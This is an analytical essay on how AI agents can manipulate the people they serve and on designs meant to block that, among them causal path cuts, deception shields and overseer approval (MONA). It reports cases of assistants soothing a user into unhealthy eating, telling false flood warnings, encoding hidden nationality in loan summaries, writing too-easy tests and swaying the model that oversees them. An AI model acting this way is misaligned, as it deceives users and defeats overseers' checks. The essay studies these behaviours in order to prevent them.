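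In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating, which leaves her truly satisfied.

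Alice herself might give a worse review to a path-cut assistant that kept to her original request. The case is invented, but it shows why we can't judge from customer satisfaction which assistant served her better. That also makes it harder to rely on the market to correct the problem.

### What could offset the disadvantage

Customers might prefer an agent that has no reason to manipulate them. Some evidence suggests that people dislike persuasion when they recognise it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot persuades less when it discloses that it is trying to persuade. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to judge political outreach. They judged it less favourably when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI.

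People are much worse at recognising manipulation for themselves. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Customers can't reward a company for avoiding dishonesty if they can't detect it.

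The risk of losing customers also restrains agents that plan for their influence. Pinterest penalised images that users closed within a second. Its overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged, so the company shortened the limit for them. A planner can learn to avoid such losses, as the agent in the clickbait example did by foreseeing the loss of trust. A path-cut agent gains an advantage only if buyers value the absence of the incentive itself and can check for it. None of these studies tested whether people would pay for that.

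Legal liability could help by making companies pay for harmful influence. A company might then accept lower revenue in exchange for fewer lawsuits, and a causal diagram could help it argue that its agent had no reason to cause the harm. This is speculation, since none of the experiments here measured the effect of liability. Liability would probably work better when a false statement costs someone money than in Alice's case, since she has no complaint.

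A rule that applied to every competitor would remove the fear of falling behind. As an invented example, suppose two feeds compete, and planning for influence gives either one 0.4% more viewing time, including 0.3% taken from its rival. If both plan, each gains only 0.1%, so that is all each would lose under a rule that stops both. A company that stops alone would end up 0.3% below where it would be if neither planned. The trials at Pinterest and Kuaishou didn't measure how much of their gains came from competitors. If most of the gains did, the industry would lose little viewing time under such a rule.

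The rule would be less effective where influence creates new revenue, as it seems to for the sales agent, because every company would give up substantial revenue by complying and so have a reason to cheat. Regulators would also need a way to detect cheating. A company could install a cut that changes nothing, like the one in the weapons game, and claim to have complied. The live comparisons that Pinterest and Kuaishou already run would be a better check than a diagram if they measured how much users changed as well as how long they stayed.

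Disclosure may be easier to enforce, because a regulator can see whether a chatbot announces that it is trying to persuade, even without knowing how the chatbot plans. The experiment on disclosure suggests that the announcement makes persuasion less effective. That would reduce the advantage of agents that plan for their influence, but only in conversations where somebody has openly asked them to persuade.

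## Can a causal cut tell manipulation from legitimate influence?

A causal cut does not distinguish manipulation from *legitimate influence*, meaning influence that a person has no good ground to object to, such as honest teaching or warning. Ideally it would block only manipulation, but a lie and a warning can both change what people do by changing what they believe. A disclosure rule is just as indiscriminate, since it applies equally to a chatbot that persuades people to evacuate and one that persuades them to overspend.

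The flood example shows the problem if the agent can also say that the chance of a flood is 90%. The true chance is still 20%, and a person who hears the true figure leaves with probability 0.9. Hearing 90% instead raises the probability of leaving to 0.95.

```
honest warning  -->  belief about the flood  -->  leaving  -->  loss
false warning   -->  belief about the flood  -->  leaving  -->  loss
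```

| Action | True cost | Cost to a path-cut agent (default: silence) |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 18 | 18 |
| Warn honestly | 3 | 19 |
| Say that the chance is 90% | **2** | 19 |

An agent that plans for its influence tells the lie, because these costs don't include the wrong of deceiving someone. A path-cut agent has no reason to lie, but it also rates the honest warning as no better than the lie. To block the lie and keep the warning, designers need to find a difference between them in the diagram. Philosophical accounts of manipulation are a natural place to look.

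### Influence that bypasses reason

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews a family of accounts on which manipulation bypasses a person's reason. In the classic picture of subliminal advertising, which is probably inaccurate, a message that nobody consciously notices makes people want a drink. This picture suggests that a designer could draw one causal arrow that reaches a person's choice through deliberation and another that goes around it, then cut the second.

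Taken literally, this account misses some manipulation. Someone can manipulate a friend by making her feel guilty, nagging her, or getting her to doubt her own judgement, and she will still be deliberating. If we instead count every non-rational influence as bypassing reason, the account wrongly includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, and even dressing well for a job interview.

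Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend another version of the idea, that manipulation is *hidden* influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits many online cases. But nagging can be manipulative too, and people usually notice it. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still starts to doubt her decision.

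Klenk also objects that this view makes manipulation depend on what the target notices rather than on what the manipulator does. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the influence is no longer hidden, so on this view the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone. Yet he did the same thing he would have done to a customer who noticed nothing. Klenk adds that the view encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them.

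For a designer, the biggest problem is the false flood warning. The person reads it, thinks about it and sensibly decides to leave, so the lie works through deliberation just as the honest warning does. The lie depends on the agent hiding that its own estimate is 20%, but this is a fact the person lacks, and the causal diagram has no separate arrow for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a suggestion by Alan Strudler that comes closer to a usable test. He says it is enough for manipulation if a chain of events has its desired effect only because the person is unaware of that chain. If the person knew how the agent had chosen its words, the honest warning would still work but the lie would not. Applying this test requires forecasting how the person would react to the message with and without that knowledge. A path-cut agent can't use such a forecast when it chooses what to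 say.

### Influence that leaves people with mistaken beliefs or feelings

Other philosophers think of manipulation as a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards they should meet, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is on something that matters little to the choice someone faces. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

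Noggle's account easily distinguishes the lie from the warning. After the warning, the person correctly thinks the chance of a flood is 20%, and after the lie, they wrongly think it is 90%. But the causal arrow from words to belief is the same in both cases, so deleting it prevents the true belief along with the false one. To use Noggle's distinction, designers would have to keep the arrow and compare the belief with the facts.

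That may be feasible for floods, but it is much harder for the states that Farquhar and colleagues call "delicate". Somebody would have to decide how frightened a person should be of a 20% risk, or how much attention a voter should give to immigration. Noggle's account needs a ranking of such states, and nobody can supply one in the cases that cuts are meant for, so the account helps least in those cases.

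Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation means trying to produce a mental state that the manipulator regards as faulty or one that really is faulty. Suppose an agent has a poor model of the river and forecasts a 90% chance of flooding. If it reports that number, it is manipulating people under the second definition but not the first. Most people would call this an honest mistake, which favours the first definition for judging the agent, though the person who leaves home for nothing may care more about the second.

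Nagging is also a difficulty here, because a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone needn't cause any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025, Noggle extended his account to cover such pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation will convince other philosophers. If Noggle is right, a designer would need to know what each person's better judgement is.

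### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk's own account concerns how the influencer chooses a method. In his definition, someone manipulates a person if two things are true:

1. They aim for the person to do, think or feel something through some method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

He applies this to the notifications from a meditation app. They aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they remind users of a good reason to pause, but they are if the designers would have sent anything that got people to open the app. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he stopped calling this attitude "carelessness" because the word suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care even though they don't care whether the other person sees a reason.

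On this account, the same true sentence can be manipulative from one agent and innocent from another, depending on why each agent chose it. One agent might say that the river could flood tonight because this shows people why they should leave. Another might say it only because, of all the sentences it considered, this one gets the most people out. The causal arrows from the sentence to the listener don't distinguish the two agents.

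Klenk's second condition for manipulation, indifference to reasons, is a problem for path-cut agents because they fully satisfy it. A recommender that gets no credit for changing its users' opinions also gets none for giving them good reasons to change their minds. When it shows a user interesting posts that also happen to radicalise them, its objective does not depend on whether the posts help the user to think. If this indifference were enough for manipulation, agents built with the cut would all be manipulative by design.

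The best reply uses the first condition, that a manipulator aims for an effect on the person. A path-cut agent has no such aim along the path its designers removed. Similarly, a lorry driver who wakes a street by driving through it at night may be inconsiderate, but hasn't manipulated anyone into waking up. This reply is convincing for an LCDT agent, because the agent can't choose an action in order to change someone's decision.

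The reply is only half convincing for the recommender that Farquhar and colleagues tested. It got no credit for changing users' tastes, but it still earned a reward for each click. A click is something a person does, and the recommender picks articles to get clicks, without regard to whether the user has a good reason to read them. Under Klenk's definition, it therefore manipulates users into clicking, even though it doesn't manipulate their tastes. Many ordinary sellers count as manipulators for the same reason, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

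People also disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could arrive at a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or we could blame designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* starts from a broader category, *non-accidental* influence, and looks for manipulation within it.

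If influence only has to be non-accidental to count as manipulation, the defence of path-cut agents is weaker. The AI in the weapons game had no incentive to change how players ranked their weapons, yet it kept pushing the mace, which seems too systematic to call an accident. The company may be manipulating players even if its software isn't, since a person can manipulate someone with a tool that has no aims.

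Under Klenk's definition, an agent avoids manipulating someone if it has no aim for that person or if it chooses its words because they reveal reasons. A causal cut removes the aim, but it also prevents the agent from choosing words for that reason. To warn people well, an agent has to aim for them to leave and prefer words that show them why, so its objective must give it credit for what they come to understand.

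Klenk doubted that machines could do this, since most of them couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That doubt looks dated now that language models can explain in detail why a river is likely to flood. It seems harder to make a model prefer that explanation to a false one that would get more people to evacuate.

### An honest investigation that doubles the convictions

A simpler proposal is to leave open the causal path through true information and block every other path. The agent could then get credit for influencing people only by telling them the truth. This would stop the false flood warning and permit the honest one. But an agent can still steer people with the truth by choosing which facts they learn.

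*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can decide what tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

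If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. He does better with a less informative investigation that has two possible results:

- If the defendant is guilty, the result always points to guilt.
- If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7.

The result therefore points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge's estimate rises to exactly

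$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result points to guilt}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

and she convicts. She is exactly indifferent at this point, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. For 100 defendants, the outcomes are:

| Investigation | Guilty, convicted | Innocent, convicted | Innocent, acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
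| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The prosecutor has doubled his convictions without making a false statement, and the judge even knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. The investigation works because a result that points to guilt raises her estimate just enough for her to convict. The other result lowers it to zero, but he loses no convictions that way because she would have acquitted that defendant anyway. The last column shows that she is right no more often than if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

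How much the prosecutor gains depends on how much evidence the judge needs. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, he could win at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases, barely more than the 30% he would win with full disclosure. By analogy, an AI adviser could influence a shopper who buys whichever phone is probably better much more in this way than it could influence a patient who wants to be nearly certain before surgery.

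The three accounts disagree about the prosecutor. He engages the judge's reason and hides nothing from her. Her estimate of 50% is exactly what the evidence supports, so he hasn't given her a faulty belief. But on Klenk's account he is manipulating her, because he chose the investigation for the convictions it would bring, without caring how well it showed her the reasons for or against them. A rule that permits all true information would allow what he does.

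A path cut like LCDT's would remove the prosecutor's reason to choose a slanted investigation, but as usual it would also remove his reason to choose an informative one.

Unlike real conversations, the model assumes that the two sides agree on the starting probabilities and that the judge has no other evidence. In the discussion of *bayesian persuasion*, a forum post that applies the model to persuasive AI, one participant doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases. Without such a list, it is hard to calculate the best possible slant, but an agent can learn by trial and error a slant that benefits it.

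Speakers can sometimes slant the truth just by how they word it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true and report the same fact, so a rule that only requires truthfulness allows either. A surgeon has to say one of them first, and some people take this as a defence of choosing the one more likely to persuade the patient.

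The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a passenger who uses a bump to push a rival out of the door just before it closes. The example matches the distinction between incidental and planned influence. Unlike a truth rule, a cut removes an AI adviser's reason to pick a wording for its effect on the patient, because the adviser gets no credit for the patient's decision. Its wording will still influence the patient, but only incidentally, like the unavoidable bumps on the train.

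### The same numbers in a better story

Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that formal structure can't settle which influence is legitimate. They use their example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and add a second example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

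Both stories have the same table of rewards:

| AI's action | Value to Bob as he was, or Diana while tired | Value to Bob as a believer, or Diana once energetic |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracies, or nudge | −100 | 100 |

Each action also has the same effect in both cases. Influence moves the person into the right-hand column, and doing nothing moves them back to the left. So an agent that converts Bob because of his later ratings will also get Diana off the couch, and an agent that leaves Bob alone because it holds his original preferences fixed will leave Diana on the couch.

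Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But an objective that depends only on these states, actions, rewards and transitions has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent that starts at random in one story or the other, and point out that any such objective would lead it to behave wrongly in at least one of them.

Someone could reject the intuition about Diana. She may have good reasons for wanting to rest, and Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her risks paternalism. If the AI should respect what she wants now, the path-cut agent is right to leave both people alone. But it would also have to leave alone anyone who would be grateful for a push, which is a serious drawback.

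A more serious objection is that the table leaves out what makes the stories different. Bob's new preferences presumably depend on false beliefs, while Diana's depend on having exercised. If the model recorded whether each person's beliefs were true, the two cases would differ. Carroll and colleagues admit that their result relies partly on such omissions, but reply that including everything that matters morally will be very hard in practice.

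They seem right about the difficulty, but the conclusion is narrower than it first appears. The argument shows that a model containing only preferences, rewards and transitions isn't enough to distinguish good influence from bad, but not that every richer model would fail. Still, a designer who adds a variable for true belief has already decided, on grounds outside the mathematics, that truth matters to legitimacy.

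The same table shows that the effect of a cut also depends on when the agent arrives. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up. An agent that holds his preferences fixed from that point expects 100 from showing him conspiracies and −100 from doing nothing, so it shows them at every step. This keeps him a believer, though left alone he would have gone back to his old views after one step. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. It happens because the agent judges its actions by the preferences Bob had when he signed up, however he came to have them, even though it doesn't aim to keep him a believer.

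### A route around the senses and judgement

A richer model might separate manipulation from legitimate influence. One participant in an online discussion of causal models and reward hacking suggested that designers add a boundary around the person. The suggestion builds on work by Andrew Critch, who describes such boundaries using *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables that carries all the influence between a thing and its surroundings.

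A bacterium has a physical version of this. Its membrane has channels that let some substances in and keep others out. A needle that pierces the membrane gives the bacterium no such control. For a person, the equivalent layer would include the skin and senses, and also the way the person interprets what they take in. Ordinary influence changes this layer, and the layer then changes the person. In the proposal, *irresistible* manipulation is influence that gets inside directly:

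```
agent's action  -->   senses and judgement  -->  beliefs and choices
agent's action  -X->  beliefs and choices
```

This is attractive because it gives designers an arrow they can delete while leaving another in place. It also explains why a person might object to the needle but not to the argument they heard, since they had a chance to refuse only the argument. And it doesn't require anyone to rank political opinions, since any opinion is acceptable if it came in through the proper channel.

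The reply in the same discussion was that this boundary is hard to define. All information changes the brain of the person who receives it, and nearly all of it comes in through the eyes and ears. A frightening image and a careful written argument both arrive as light on the retina, yet the designer would need to define the layer so that the argument passes through it and the image goes around it.

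The boundary also varies from person to person. A countdown clock on a shopping site may rush one customer into buying, while another recognises the trick and ignores it. The participant who proposed the boundary had criticised the idea of covert influence on similar grounds, because almost anything can appeal to somebody's biases. The participant also accepted that real boundaries leak, so the causal arrow that designers want to delete is never completely absent, even in ordinary conversation.

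An experiment might roughly locate the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence by keeping a message's style the same and varying how good its reasons are. In an invented example, a calm flood warning gets 90% of people to leave when it cites a rising river gauge and 15% when it cites a horoscope, while a warning with sirens and flashing lights gets 70% to leave in both cases. The second result suggests that people who hear the sirens are barely weighing the reasons. It wouldn't show that the sirens are illegitimate, because a real flood may leave people no time to think.

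A forged gauge reading would easily pass this experiment, because people would respond to it as they do to a genuine one. Lies often work by giving false information to people whose judgement is sound. Cutting the paths that bypass people's senses and judgement might therefore block an image too brief to notice and still allow the honest flood warning. But it would also allow a false warning, unless designers checked the agent's statements against the actual river level.

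## What designs keep some good influence, and at what price?

Comparing an agent's statements with the actual river level would block the false flood warning but allow the honest one. Several other designs try to block only some influence. They all require designers to know more about people, or about good conduct, than blocking all influence does.

### Cutting preferences and leaving beliefs open

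The mildest change is to cut fewer paths. In their recommendation simulation, Farquhar and colleagues cut the path through users' preferences and left the one through their loyalty. A designer could likewise cut preferences and leave beliefs open:

```
agent's words  -->   beliefs      -->  choices  -->  reward
agent's words  -X->  preferences  -->  choices
beliefs        -X->  preferences
```

This agent has a reason to warn people about floods, and also to exaggerate the risk.

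The cut in the third line keeps the agent from getting credit for changing preferences by first changing beliefs. But the cut exists only in the agent's calculation. In real people, beliefs affect preferences, so an agent that changes what someone believes may also change what they like.

The partial cut protects people's preferences only if changing their beliefs isn't worthwhile to the agent by itself. Suppose a meal-kit company's agent can spread a false story about filthy restaurant kitchens. The average customer who believes it orders 3 extra meals out of fear, then gradually loses the taste for eating out and orders 20 more. An ordinary agent counts all 23 extra orders, while an agent with the partial cut counts only the 3 that come from fear. If complaints about the story would offset 5 orders per customer, only the ordinary agent tells it. If they would offset only 1, both agents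 tell it, and customers' tastes change.

It is also hard to tell beliefs and preferences apart. Designers usually infer preferences from people's choices, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the standard methods assume people choose with full information. A designer using such a method might conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who wrongly thinks a medicine is dangerous just dislikes taking it. The agent would then get no credit for correcting that person's false belief.

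One proposed option is to score outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would remove the reward for telling someone that a failed booking had succeeded, but not the reward for the false flood warning, because the warning really does get more people out of their houses.

### Scoring by the preferences a person already has

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user can change. They write $\theta_t$ for the user's state of mind at step *t*, including anything that affects how they judge outcomes, and $R_\theta(t)$ for the rating a user in state $\theta$ would give to what happens at step *t*. A recommender that maximises total clicks is roughly maximising the sum of $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, in which each step is rated by the user as they are at that step.

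That sum can favour influence that nobody wants. In one of their examples, the ratings are:

| Agent's action | Original state of mind | Influenced state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 5 | 25 |
| Influence them | 0 | 20 |

In both states of mind, the person prefers to be left alone. But over ten steps, an agent that never influences them collects a total reward of 50, while one that influences them at every step except the last collects 185, because the influenced person rates everything higher.

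A simple remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person started with:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t<H} R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

Here π is the agent's policy and H is the number of steps, counted from zero. The agent can now influence people in ways they would have welcomed at the start. But it will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was one when he signed up, as the previous section explained. Asking him again later may not help, because he may ask for more of the same.

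This objective can also drive people away from the preferences it uses. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10. The assistant scores that life by Derek's original ambition, so it gets him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him to remain one.

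One could defend the first push, since Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy. It is much harder to defend the years of encouragement afterwards, when he wants to stop but his wish doesn't affect the assistant's score.

Another option is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t<H}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$$

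The formula weights each state of mind by how likely it would be under the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, in which the agent does nothing. This resembles the policy baseline for a path-specific objective. The weighting accounts for people who would have changed their minds anyway. If Bob signs up as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest after one step, the agent plans to show him conspiracies once and then stop.

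Even this protection depends on when the agent does the calculation. A path-specific agent recalculates at every decision. Each time, Bob is still a believer and would change his mind only after the current step, so the agent shows him another conspiracy. Carroll and colleagues confirm that the lock-in returns for agents that replan in this way.

The objective also gives the agent no credit for improving a person's preferences beyond what would have happened without the agent. If a student came to love mathematics only because of a tutor, for example, the tutor's score wouldn't include the student's pleasure in it. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the assistant still turns him into an unhappy poet.

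### Allowing only the changes that would have happened anyway

A stricter design limits how the person really changes, whatever the agent's reasons:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t<H} R_{\theta_t}(t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the whole course of the person's states of mind. The agent may please the person as they are at each step, but only with policies under which those states develop exactly as they would if the agent did nothing.

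Unlike a path cut, this also rules out incidental influence, so a recommender couldn't radicalise a user as a side effect of showing interesting posts. Derek would be safe from his assistant, and so would Bob.

These designs give up a great deal. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, inaction is the only policy left. A real news feed would have similar trouble. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, accurate recommendations change users' tastes faster than random ones do, so if "inaction" means showing random articles, the constraint forbids accurate recommendations.

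Designers could permit a small difference instead, as *Constructive Alignment* proposes. They would then have to decide how much change is acceptable, and a limit on the amount of change would not distinguish a student who comes to enjoy reading from one who comes to enjoy gambling.

These designs also need a definition of inaction. For a social media feed, it could mean random posts, posts in date order or no feed at all, and each would leave users with different preferences.

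### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows influence if every version of the person agrees that it is an improvement. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total that a policy earns when a person in state of mind θ rates all of it. The policy must meet two conditions:

1. $V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable θ, meaning every state of mind that some policy could bring about.
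2. No other policy that meets the first condition does at least as well for every θ and better for one.

The first condition is *unambiguous desirability*, the "UD" in the name. The second, *Pareto efficiency*, requires the agent to choose something better than inaction when it can.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career without comparing the cook's happiness with the teacher's. This is an advantage because nobody knows how to measure the two on the same scale.

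A person's possible selves disagree about most changes more than this. Diana, the tired woman on the couch, rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge to exercise at −100. Over ten steps, leaving her alone is worth 100 to her tired self, and a single nudge reduces that total to −10. Her tired self's objection rules out every nudge, even though her energetic self would be glad of them. ParetoUD permits only inaction for Diana, Bob and Derek.

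The veto also gets stricter the more ways a person could change. Suppose an AI offers to teach Bob how to check a source. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who would hate such lessons, that possible future self's objection is enough to block them, even if Bob never changes that way.

Unanimity doesn't rule out unpleasant methods either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD allows the AI to scare him.

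But Charlie ends up feeling worse. The original Charlie would rate two units at 0, while the anxious Charlie rates them at −5. The anxiety lowers his ratings whatever he drinks, so it cancels out when ParetoUD compares two policies using the same Charlie's ratings. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. It seems to be a weakness, because frightening people into doing what they already want to do is a common form of manipulation.

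To use any of these objectives except scoring by initial preferences, designers need to predict how people's states of mind develop. For ParetoUD, they also need ratings from every self a person could become. Carroll and colleagues assume designers know all this. They suggest designers could learn it by studying many different people, provided that people in the same state of mind react alike.

### Asking people how they want to change

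Someone who smokes may want to stop wanting cigarettes. The objectives above don't directly account for this wish, because their ratings cover actions and outcomes but not changes in the person. Carroll and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest including people's preferences about such changes. Matija Franklin and others had drawn attention to these *meta-preferences* in 2022.

A simple version adds a term to the original preferences:

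$$R_{\theta_0}(t) + C_{\theta_0}(\theta_t \to \theta_{t+1})$$

The new term, C, is the value the person originally placed on changing in that way. Suppose Diana, when tired, values a nudge at −100 but would value becoming energetic at 150. The nudge is then worth −100 + 150 = 50 to her, more than the 10 for being left alone. If Bob values becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000, showing him conspiracies is worth −100 − 1,000 = −1,100. The agent therefore nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone, although the two cases had identical numbers without C.

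This design keeps a lot of good influence, including coaching, therapy and help with breaking habits, and lets the person decide which changes are good. If Diana would rather stay on the couch, the agent respects that choice.

Designers have to ask people how they want to change before the agent can influence their answers. Otherwise the agent could get more reward by first persuading Bob that he would like to become a conspiracy theorist. Designers therefore have to treat these meta-preferences as delicate and hold them fixed, which brings back a milder form of lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when they ask him, he may say that he never wants to change.

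People can also be wrong about how a change will feel. Derek might sincerely endorse becoming a poet, and the design would then let his assistant make him miserable. A right to withdraw consent would help Derek, but it would also let Alice cancel the healthy eating plan she had asked her assistant to protect from her later requests.

A person can endorse a change without endorsing every method of bringing it about. Diana may want more energy but not want the AI to lie about her health to get her to exercise. The term C would have to depend on the agent's method as well as the result, and few people could list in advance every method they would object to.

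### Rejecting deceptive policies

Another approach, which Sahbane and colleagues call *shielding*, lets the agent plan its influence but rejects any plan that involves deception. It succeeded in the betting game, where the path-specific agent had no reason to report anything useful.

The shield uses a definition of deception based on behaviour. An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. A signaller then deceives a target about a claim if three things hold:

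- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target believes the claim, and it is false.
- The signaller doesn't believe the claim.

Intention is defined by comparing the signaller's policy with a safe *reference policy*, such as always telling the truth. The signaller intended to cause the target's decision if, with that decision guaranteed, it would have been content to follow the reference policy instead.

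Training works like this:

1. Start with a reference policy that is known to be safe.
2. Find a policy that scores higher.
3. Test the new policy for deception in every situation the signaller could face.
4. If it never deceives, make it the new reference policy. Otherwise, reject it and keep the old one.

In the betting game, the signaller sees one of three numbers and whether misleading the target would be profitable, so there are six situations. The policy of lying whenever that is profitable deceives the target in three of them, and the shield rejects it. Truthful reporting passes in all six. The signaller then gives up only the extra profit from lying. It still earns its reward by influencing the target's bet, so it has a reason to report clearly.

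Testing every situation is easy when there are six, but 20 yes-or-no facts produce more than a million, and a conversation can depend on far more facts than that. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample instead, though a sample can miss a rare lie. This matters because some chatbots manipulated only the most susceptible 2% of users.

The shield also needs a safe policy to start from and a model of how the target would react to different observations. The researchers don't know whether the method reliably finds good policies in larger problems.

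Designers must also choose the right claims to test. Suppose they test the flood agent on the claim "the river will flood tonight". After the false 90% warning, the person leaves as if this were true. The agent also acts as if it were true, since it would not have given the warning if it had known that the river wouldn't flood. By the behavioural definition, the agent believes the claim, so the shield detects no deception. To catch the lie, designers have to test the claim "the forecast is 90%".

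Even a perfect test for deception would allow nagging, pressure and appeals to vanity, as long as they created no false belief.

### Having an overseer judge each step in advance

A path-cut agent doesn't warn anyone about the flood because it gets no credit for the person's response. Somebody else could work out the value of a warning and reward the agent for giving one. *MONA* describes a training method that does this, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. An overseer judges how much each action is likely to help later on, and the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate score:

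$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval. The agent gets no credit for what happens at later steps.

In the flood example, a warning has an immediate reward of −1. An overseer who knows how people respond would add 16 for the loss the warning is likely to prevent, for a total of 15. The barrier gets −10 + 18 = 8 and silence gets 0, so the agent warns the person. If the agent proposes to say 90%, the overseer can refuse to approve it.

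The method keeps the good influence that an overseer can foresee, but it can't prevent manipulation within a single step. *MONA* gives the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. If the overseer falls for the flattery, the agent has an incentive to flatter. It is safer if the overseer is someone other than the user and each step is small enough to judge.

### How much approval costs

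The experiments in *MONA* are about cheating at tasks rather than manipulating users, but one comes close to manipulation. A language model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

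With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its choice of words. In its summaries, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. The model trained with approval didn't do this. It scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, so the accuracy it lost came from cheating.

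In a programming task, the model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with approval scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on a separate, more thorough set.

The overseer has to predict an action's effects without observing them. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The summariser soon learned to sway that copy by making the summary sound more positive or negative. Similarly, if an overseer rated an assistant's reply by simulating the rest of the conversation with a user, as CollabLLM's training does, the assistant would have a reason to manipulate the simulated user.

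The agent also doesn't learn any strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant Go move that experts at first took for a blunder. A teacher with a strange but effective way to explain fractions would face the same problem. In 2025, *MONA* advised against training the systems of the time this way, because the risks were still limited.

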